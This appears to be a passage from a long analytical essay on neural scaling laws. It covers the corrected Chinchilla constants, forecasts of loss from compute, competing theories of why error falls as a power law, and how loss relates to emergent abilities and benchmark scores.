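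Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's other methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

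| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model, published constants | Loss | Best model, corrected constants | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 4.1 billion parameters, 0.24 trillion tokens | 2.18 | 7.0 billion parameters, 0.14 trillion tokens | 2.17 |
| 6 × 10²³ (about Chinchilla's budget) | 33 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 1.93 | 74 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.97 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 262 billion parameters, 38 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 782 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens | 1.89 |

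The two sets of constants predict almost the same loss at the smallest compute budget, but their predictions diverge as the budget grows. At the largest budget, the published constants predict a loss of 1.81. Under the corrected constants, no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.82.

The re-analysis makes the formula more credible, because all three of Hoffmann's methods now agree, though it weakens confidence in any particular set of constants. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found even the corrected fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

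### Forecasts of models that nobody had trained

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss on a body of computer code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, using a curve with a floor fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was very accurate. But OpenAI published it only after the result was known and withheld the model's size and compute, so outsiders cannot check the calculation or find out whether similar forecasts failed.

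Delphi, a set of 88 language models from the open project Marin, allows a public test of how well training compute predicts loss. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the models' losses. It reports that 81 of the models used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the other seven used more. The largest used 10²³ FLOP, 333 times the most compute used by any of the 81. The Delphi team's own forecast, fitted to the 81 models, missed the losses of the seven larger ones by 0.018 nats on average. A plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 81 models missed by 0.149 nats.

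The team's forecast succeeded, while the plain formula's miss was serious, given that a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.20 to 0.25 in the worked example. That comparison is rough because Delphi measures loss on different text. The team had also chosen training settings meant to suit runs of different lengths. According to the model page for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, its recipe adjusts the learning rate by a set rule as runs get longer.

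The method works outside language too. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to models of particle-physics data. A curve fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP predicted to within 1% the losses of five later models, the largest of which used 113 times as much compute.

These tests all measure how well the formula predicts loss from compute. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach some level of performance has to do the reverse and estimate how much compute a given loss will take. The formula is much less precise when used this way, because the curve is nearly flat at large budgets and a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. With the corrected constants, an error of 0.018 nats is equivalent to a factor of two in compute at Chinchilla's budget, and to a factor of more than five at a hundred times that budget.

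In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured the problem on four published sets of runs, including Delphi. They applied the standard fitting procedure and then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had stopped short of the best fit, as Hoffmann's had. Better fitting would not remove all of it, since on artificial data the estimates from two fits both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

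### What the constants depend on

The formula applies to one way of building models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a "local empirical model" because its slope can differ between experimental conditions. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their constants depended on how they split text into tokens and had no fundamental meaning.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code and on a different collection of web text, and the best split of compute between model size and training data barely changed. Besiroglu and colleagues, however, cite later work in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. A single curve for average error also hides differences between kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track how those differences change with scale.

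*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the corrected rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget. But developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. They knowingly accept a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute.

Hoffmann's runs never repeated training data, so the formula assumes that developers always have fresh text. When developers reuse text, each repetition teaches the model less, and D no longer means the same thing. The formula also assumes that limits on model size and on data add to the loss separately, whereas *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact. On one set of runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds, but by only about 6% at the points farthest from the fitted data.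 *ScAn-Bench* (2026) finds that Chinchilla's formula predicts loss better than Kaplan's, but can fit the data well without recovering the true constants.

### Curves that bend

A straight line on logarithmic axes may also change slope. In 2023 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken neural scaling law, which joins several power laws smoothly together. With one break, it has the form

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

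where y is the loss or another measure of error, x is an input such as compute, a is the floor and d is the position of the break. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the slope is −c₀. When x is far above d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). A positive c₁ means that returns improve after the break, and a negative one means that they worsen. The number f sets how gradual the change is.

In 2026 Caballero and colleagues extended this to several inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Their formula can also represent a loss that rises, as happens when a model sees the same examples too often. It predicted points kept out of the fit considerably better than the older formulas they compared it with.

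Because this formula is so flexible, the test on held-out points is the important evidence. But the formula can find a break only if the data show some sign of it. If f is small, the bend is sharp, and runs well below the break point d look the same whether or not a break is coming. A developer who has trained models up to 10²⁶ FLOP cannot rule out a sharp break at 10²⁸ by fitting the existing runs more carefully. Such a break might mean that further reductions in error take less compute than the trend predicts, or more.

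### Ord's objection: steep diminishing returns

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the charts in Kaplan's paper show accuracy scaling poorly with compute, even though they look like steady progress. Both axes are logarithmic, and the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude while the loss axis covers about half of one. Cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 means the required compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast.

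Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given accuracy by some factor each year, but do not change how steeply it grows with accuracy. He describes scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the 20th power depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability a model gives the correct token rises twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, but Ord counts this as a doubling of accuracy. Kaplan's formula also sets no minimum for the loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the minimum is above 1.5, so no amount of compute could take the loss from 3 to 1.5. That is worse than Ord's figure suggests, but halving the gap between the loss and its minimum takes about 49 times the compute, rather than a million times. Returns diminish steeply on any of these scales. How much that matters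 depends on how a small reduction in loss affects a model's abilities, which the loss formula does not predict.

Ord explains why AI companies were still right to be impressed by the scaling laws. When the laws appeared, the largest training runs cost so little compared with what a big company could afford that spending could grow thousands of times over. A model's economic value might also rise much faster than its measured accuracy. AI can therefore progress quickly from year to year even though each dollar spent brings little improvement.

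Lu makes a related argument, though he does not address Ord. He separates the computation that training a model requires from the time and electricity needed to perform it. The scaling law concerns only the computation, so diminishing returns need not stop progress if chips, software and algorithms keep reducing the time and electricity that computation takes. But progress then depends on repeated efficiency gains, which the scaling law does not predict.

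The formula contains no dates, so predicting when the loss will fall also requires an assumption about how fast training compute will grow. If compute grows fourfold a year, the rate that Ord takes from Epoch AI, developers will take 2.8 years to reach the 49-fold increase that halves the gap. If it doubles every two years, they will take about 11 years. If it stops growing and methods stay the same, the loss will stop falling, which is consistent with the formula.

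*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) offers some evidence against Ord's claim that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor. It tests a method in which the model grows during training. The method appears to improve the scaling exponent, so the saving rises with scale. It needs 1.6 times less compute than ordinary training at 10²⁰ FLOP and, by extrapolation, 2.7 times less at 10²⁵. A model trained with 8 times the most compute used to fit the curve matched the forecast, but 10²⁵ FLOP is thousands of times more compute than that. Even if the extrapolation holds, returns to compute would still diminish, though slightly more slowly.

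### The five tests

| Test | Result for compute and loss |
|---|---|
| Range of fit | Strong. Kaplan's relation covers eight orders of magnitude of compute, and similar curves appear in images, speech and particle physics. |
| Unseen cases | Good for loss, with public successes at up to a few hundred times the fitted compute. Weak for the compute needed to reach a given loss. |
| Stability | Mixed. The general shape survives changes in data and design, but the constants often do not. |
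| Explanation | Partial. Theories account for the power-law shape, but researchers still have to measure the constants. |
| Known limits | Partial. Reused text and a changed recipe are known hazards, but a sharp break beyond the data would come without warning. |

The link between training compute and error is far more law-like than the Titius–Bode rule, because it has passed many tests on models that were not used to fit it. It is less law-like than radioactive decay, mainly because its constants depend on the training recipe. A developer who plans to scale up an unchanged recipe a hundredfold needs a kind of prediction that has already worked. But Aschenbrenner forecasts a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, and about half of it, in orders of magnitude, comes from better algorithms. Better algorithms change the recipe, so a curve fitted to the old recipe cannot predict how large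 those gains will be.

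## Why error falls as a power law

A theory that explained why loss follows a power law might predict how a new training recipe would change the curve and where the curve would stop, which fitting alone cannot do. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a fitted power law does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it. A convincing theory would derive the exponent from something researchers can measure separately, and the exponent predicted from that measurement would have to match the fitted one. Most of the theories below concern the excess loss, the gap between a model's loss and the floor.

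### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from ordinary curve-fitting. Suppose a model has to learn a smooth function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. It divides the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length s and approximates the function separately in each. The number of cubes is

N = s^(−d)

If the model uses a sloping straight-line approximation in each cube, its error is proportional to s², and its squared error to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

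excess loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan expected the same result to hold with the number of parameters in place of the number of cubes. The standard loss for language models gives the same exponent as squared error. Real data have thousands of input variables or more, but Sharma and Kaplan assumed that a trained network reduces them to a much smaller number of independent directions of variation. This number is called the intrinsic dimension d, and the data then lie on a surface called the data manifold.

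The theory suggests why the power law holds over such a wide range of model sizes. In three dimensions, filling the same space with cubes half as wide takes 8 times as many. In 53 dimensions, it takes 2⁵³ times as many, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Performance should change smoothly over a single halving, which in 53 dimensions covers almost 16 orders of magnitude in model size.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the predicted exponent by training networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The dimension d they measured inside the trained networks closely matched 4/α, where α is the exponent for model size. The match was weaker for language. Kaplan's team had measured an α of 0.076 for language models, which implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured 90 or more inside a small version of GPT-2. The theory allows this because 4/d is a minimum for α, and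 loss can fall faster if the data have a simple structure. But the method of measuring dimension is less reliable above about 20, and the estimate of α has since been revised. The corrected Chinchilla constants give 0.348, which implies a dimension of about 11.5, much further from 90.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to training data. As the number of examples D grows, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent also depends on 1/d. The paper distinguished this from a second regime, in which one resource is already plentiful compared with the other. In that regime, as the amount x of the plentiful resource grows, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/x, whatever the data.

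In their image experiments, adding noise to the pictures strongly changed the exponent, while merging 100 categories into broader ones did not. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. On standard image collections, however, they found the relation to 4/d "less clear" than in artificial experiments.

### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats prediction as a collection of separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact. It assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that the model learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the skills' frequencies of use follow a power law, as word frequencies in natural language roughly do.

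Number the skills from the most to the least common, and let skill k be the one needed for a fraction

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / Z

of predictions, where Z is a constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. Predictions have an average loss of a if the model has the skill they need and b if it lacks it. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its loss is

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

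The sum in brackets is close to the area under the frequency curve beyond n, which is n^(−α)/(αZ). Therefore

L − a ≈ (b − a)/(αZ) × n^(−α)

The exponent drops from 1+α to α because there are about n skills between rank n and rank 2n, each with a frequency of roughly n^(−(1+α)), and n × n^(−(1+α)) = n^(−α). If α is 1, for example, a model with the 10 most common skills lacks the skill it needs for 5.8% of predictions, while a model with the 100 most common lacks it for 0.6%.

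If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for model size is α. Michaud and colleagues also assume that learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples of it. A skill ten times rarer then takes ten times as much data to learn, so the exponent for data is smaller, α/(1+α).

The first test of the idea used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies were set to follow a power law. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but different subtasks at different network sizes, so the average loss fell smoothly. This shows the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

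It is harder to show that language has that structure. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083 for six models from the public Pythia family, leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, skill frequencies should then fall with a slope of −1.083. To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model had predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. That is consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's, so the test barely constrains the theory. Most tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on many skills, but concede that a smooth underlying process might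 be a simpler explanation.

The relation between the two exponents is easier to check. Given the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 for model size, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning (2025)* similarly reports that the theory predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

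### Redundancy in the data

In *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, Bi and Calhoun (2025) use an older statistical theory of learning from data that vary much more in some directions than in others. They assume that the variation in the i-th strongest direction falls as i^(−β). (The paper prints the exponent as −1/β, but its result requires −β.) They call data more redundant when β is small, which means the variation is spread over many directions.

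A learning method has to ignore directions in which the variation is below some cutoff λ. A low cutoff captures more of the pattern but also fits more of the noise in the n training examples. Leaving out constants, the excess loss is

λ^(2s) + (1/n) × λ^(−1/β)

where s measures how far the pattern lies in the strong directions. The first term is the part of the pattern that the method misses, and the second is the noise it fits. At the best cutoff the two are of similar size, so λ ∝ n^(−1/(2s+1/β)). Putting this back into the first term gives

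excess loss ∝ n^(−α), where α = 2s/(2s + 1/β)

Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.366 would follow if β were 2 and s were 0.14, or if β were 1.25 and s were 0.23. Unless someone measures β and s for language, the formula can match nearly any exponent between 0 and 1. Bi and Calhoun ran their experiments on artificial data and confirmed, for example, that correlation between successive examples raises the error without changing the slope. They extend the theory to transformers by assuming that the variation falls off in the same way.

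This account overlaps with the earlier ones. Bahri and colleagues had shown that if variation falls as i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as D^(−α). Their derivation sums over a missing tail, as in the quantization model. They also showed that data on a smooth surface of dimension d can produce this fall in variation, with α proportional to 1/d.

The accounts based on skills and redundancy both assume a power law in the data and derive one for the loss. This would merely restate the scaling law if the loss curve were the only evidence for the power law in the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) avoids this problem by predicting the data exponent from two properties of natural text. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, report the predicted exponent as 0.14 to 0.19. They say this agrees with the early part of training, but it is only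 about half of Chinchilla's fitted value.

### Superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look for the cause inside the model. A language model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space whose dimension, m, is the model's width. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another. A model with a few thousand dimensions has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, so many of the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When one concept is active, the overlaps slightly activate others, which causes errors.

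The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m. If these overlaps cause the error, doubling the width halves it:

excess loss ∝ 1/m

In a simplified model, Liu and colleagues found this result for a wide range of concept frequencies, including some that did not follow a power law. When they made the model store only the most common concepts, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as in the quantization model.

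Liu and colleagues have better evidence from real language models than the other theories do. Across four public model families, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's constants imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to 1, but each falls short by about twice its stated uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also found that overlaps in the models' final layer shrank roughly as 1/m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks (2026)* objects that measurements of the final layer do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It proposes testing whether the overlaps predict how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

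### Whether the exponents are universal

Liu and Gore combine superposition with two other mechanisms in one formula:

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

Here L₀ is the floor, τ is training time (the learning rate summed over all steps), m is width and ℓ is the number of layers. The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the signal that drives further learning fades as a power law. The last term is based on the assumption that the layers make similar small corrections, whose errors partly average out.

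Liu and Gore propose that these exponents are the same for all current language models, and that data and design change only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃. A model has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so at the best proportions its width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), and the exponent for model size is 1/3. Dividing compute optimally between size and training then gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute. This prediction falls between the values from Chinchilla's constants, which are 0.154 as published and 0.178 as corrected. With an exponent of 1/6, halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute.

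The formula fits Pythia, Chinchilla's runs and a third family, Farseer. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four of the Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, so they left out the least-trained Chinchilla runs and, when fitting width and depth, the two smallest Pythia models. That is reasonable, but it leaves less data to test the formula.

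Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that very different constants can fit the same runs about equally well, so a good fit with fixed exponents does not rule out different exponents. Liu and Gore themselves call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) provide evidence both for and against the view that scaling laws need a power law in the data. They trained small transformers on random walks, which are sequences of steps between linked points in a network. The loss followed a power law even though neither the network nor the walks contained one. This supports Liu and Gore's view that the data does not need one.

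But the exponents in the random walks were about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, rather than the 1/3 that Liu and Gore predict. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on real language and on progressively simpler imitations of it, the model-size exponent changed steadily while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. Liu and Gore could reply that their exponents apply only when a few continuations are much more likely than the rest, which was not the case in the random walks, where about 13 next steps were equally likely.

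The reason error falls as a power law affects how much improved methods can achieve. If the exponents are fixed, new data and algorithms can lower the error curve but not steepen it. Toby Ord assumes this about algorithms. If Bi and Calhoun are right, reducing redundancy would steepen the curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites work by Sorscher and colleagues in which carefully selecting training data made error fall faster than a power law.

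The theories also disagree about reused text. Liu and Gore expect further training on the same text to keep lowering the loss, provided the text is varied and good enough. In the quantization model, a network cannot learn a skill that has too few examples in its training set, however many times it trains on them.

### Whether the power law is an artefact

In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn against treating scaling laws like physical laws, which have centuries of precise experiments behind them. The exponents can depend on how developers prepare the data and on how a network learns. They add that even the form of the equation may be "an artifact of overly-constrained fits".

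They cite Barkeshli and colleagues for this last point, but the finding is narrower. Barkeshli and colleagues found that Hoffmann's joint formula for model size and data often fitted much worse than a small neural network trained to predict the losses, and they criticised it for lacking theoretical support. When they varied model size or data alone, a power law with a floor fitted well. Its average squared error was smaller than an exponential curve's by a factor of 50 to 100 for data and 5 to 100 for model size, with one exception.

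The warning therefore applies mainly to how the effects of size and data combine. Fitting better than an exponential is a fairly weak test, though, and it does not rule out a power law whose slope later changes. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science (2026)* compared four candidate curves for the effect of more data and found that one whose exponent changes at a crossover fit best, although each fit used only seven points.

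Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Sharma and Kaplan compared their theory with an exponent that Kaplan's team had fitted without a floor, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence for the theory.

### What physicists get from a derivation

Physics has a well-understood case in which different systems follow power laws with the same exponent. A magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature T_c, and as its temperature T rises towards T_c, its magnetisation shrinks as (T_c − T)^β. For one large class of magnets, β is about 0.326. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks to zero with the same exponent near their critical point, although these fluids and magnets have almost nothing else in common.

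In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson explained this with the renormalisation group, a method of repeatedly averaging over small regions and following how the description of the material changes. Most microscopic details drop out of the description, leaving the dimension of space and the symmetry of the material, which fix the exponent. Physicists still have to measure the critical temperature and the coefficients for each material. Liu and Gore's proposal separates exponents from coefficients in the same way.

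With this theory, physicists can calculate the exponent without fitting it to data from magnets, and they know which changes to a material would alter it. They can also predict where the power law will fail. Near the critical temperature, atoms line up over a distance that grows as |T − T_c|^(−0.63), and the law fails once this distance reaches the width of the sample. A sample ten times as wide therefore follows the law until it is about 39 times closer to the critical temperature.

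Theories of neural scaling have not reached this point. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression (2024)* applies related mathematics to simple learning methods and finds that exponents other than 1 depend on details of the data and the model. In a magnet, details of this kind don't affect the exponents. Liu and Gore's exponents would be more like those of physics, but they write that nobody yet knows which other classes exist or what sets the boundaries between them.

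Several mechanisms can produce the same curve, which helps explain why power laws appear in so many kinds of data. It also means a developer cannot tell from the curve which mechanism produced it, and each would stop producing it under different conditions.

| Explanation | When the power law would end or change | What a forecaster would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | When models become fine enough to resolve extra directions of variation that smaller models could not detect | How thin those directions are, and a reliable dimension for language |
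| Skills by frequency | When skill frequencies stop following a power law | The frequencies of skills that no model has learned yet |
| Redundancy | When variation in the data stops falling as a power law | The weakest directions, which existing datasets may be too small to reveal |
| Superposition | When errors from processing in the layers outweigh errors from overlaps; Liu and colleagues expect these to become important above about 70 billion parameters | How loss depends on depth |

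Sharma and Kaplan come closest to giving a numerical limit. They predict that the logarithm of the largest model size that still follows the power law grows in proportion to d, but they give no figure for language. Their artificial experiments roughly agreed with the prediction, but relied on an arbitrary loss to stand in for the floor and on extrapolating some of the curves to reach it. In other runs the power law ended earlier, apparently because training failed, which the theory does not cover.

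The floor is the only limit that nearly all these theories share. None of them predicts its value, so researchers have to estimate it from the same fits as the other constants.

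## From lower error to new abilities

A forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do, because loss is an average over every token in a test text and only a few of those tokens bear on any particular ability. A model could lower its loss by the same amount by learning some chemistry or by learning where people put commas. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual passages rose and fell suddenly while the average over the whole collection declined smoothly.

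Even on a single test, the model with the lower loss may get fewer answers right. Take 100 questions with two options each. One model always gives its preferred option a probability of 60% and is right 80 times, for a loss of 0.59. Another always gives its preferred option 99% and is right 85 times, but its loss is 0.70, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives the general rule that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so both measures rank models in the same order.)

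Among models that have only been pretrained, those with lower loss usually get higher scores. A member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, said that lower loss means "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways." Forecasting danger requires knowing which abilities a model gains and at what loss it gains them.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a method that uses loss alone, which Yuxi Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024) explains. A judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If a model wrote it, each token gives the judge some evidence, on average equal to the gap between the model's loss and the floor. Reaching odds of ten to one takes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so

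tokens needed ≈ 2.3 / (L − E)

Text from a model with a gap of 0.1 nats can be distinguished from human writing after about 23 tokens. To stay indistinguishable for a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, the model would need a gap of 0.00023 nats. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, shrinking the gap that far takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ times the compute. Liu estimated that a model that writes human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

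That is the amount needed for an imitation that a judge can't detect, but a system can do research without passing for a human author. By 2026 OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics with a tiny fraction of that amount.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

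Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols it got wrong, the improvement became smooth. When they used many more test questions, they found that the small models were already doing slightly better than chance. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

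For example, suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and the loss on each step halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The chance of getting one step right is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss).

| Compute | Loss per step | One step right | Average steps right out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.00001% |
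| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |

Someone who gave each of the three smallest models 50 such tasks would expect about one success in 150 attempts, and might conclude that the models lacked the ability. Two further tenfold increases bring the success rate to 37%, even though performance on the individual steps never changes abruptly.

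Schaeffer and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that these jumps are unpredictable in principle. It is a weaker answer to worries about danger thresholds, because most of the dangerous tasks in catastrophe arguments succeed only if every part does. A model that completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in, so the last column is the right score for judging these thresholds, and the rise in it is real.

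The smooth measure also helps only a forecaster who knows what the steps are. If the task turns out to have 20 steps, the model with 10,000 units of compute succeeds 14% of the time instead of 37%. A further complication with multiple-choice tests is that a model's score depends on the probability it gives to the listed wrong answers as well as to the right one, and scaling may raise both.

One contributor to the forum discussion *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* repeated an older complaint that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity" on a standard test text. People were impressed because GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, which they had no reason to expect from its loss.

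### Predicting benchmark scores

The evidence is divided on whether scores can be forecast in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-analysed existing results on 46 tasks, from models of up to about 7 billion parameters that another group had trained. On 18 of the tasks (39%), the score improved along a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, scores stayed flat, jumped, worsened, rose and fell, or were too noisy to show a trend.

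They also found that small changes to an experiment could change the curve. Switching the text used to measure loss could reverse the ranking of two training datasets. The same task could scale smoothly in one research group's set-up and irregularly in another's.

In December 2025 researchers at Apple reported a more hopeful result. They skipped loss and fitted the benchmark score directly to training compute. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, scores on several popular benchmarks followed

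−ln Q = A × C^(−α)

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 30% to 50%, the formula predicts 67% after the next tenfold increase and 79% after the one after that. The researchers checked it on models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens drawn from two mixtures of data. It extrapolated better than the usual two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then the score from loss, and so adds the errors of both stages.

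The ten-step example fits this formula exactly, since −ln Q there is ten times the loss per step. A score can therefore jump and still be predictable. But it is hard to measure early enough, because a developer would need thousands of attempts to distinguish a success rate of 0.03% from zero.

The two results are compatible. Apple's researchers kept their training recipe fixed within each curve and chose well-known benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues looked across many tasks. Apple's models were also small. A 17-billion-parameter model trained on all 350 billion tokens would have used about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighth of GPT-3's compute. A developer who keeps the same recipe can probably predict next year's score on a familiar benchmark, but neither study offers a way to predict an ability that nobody has a test for.

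### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders could compare loss with ability only in models much weaker than the best. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports the losses of the company's main models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model on a fixed sample of its own private code that was not on the internet. Pachocki argued that tracking loss is key to understanding progress in AI, and proposed loss as a shared measure on which developers could base common limits.

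The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The second column below converts the loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, the basis of OpenAI's later reasoning models |
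| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Models of 2026 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Models of 2026 | Solutions to a series of long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | None yet | Further abilities, which nobody yet knows how to test for |

The typical probability rose by ten percentage points between a chatbot and a system that solves open mathematical problems. OpenAI filled in the first four rows of the chart after seeing what the models could do. Only the last row is a forecast, and it doesn't specify an ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. That seems true, and it applies equally to people who expect the next level to be dangerous and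 people who expect it to be harmless.

Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the floor for this text, and that small reductions in loss near the floor might bring large gains in ability. The floor also affects how much compute the next reduction takes. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes over 80 times the compute if the floor is 0.65, because that step removes more than half of the remaining gap, but only 2.2 times if the floor is 0.30.

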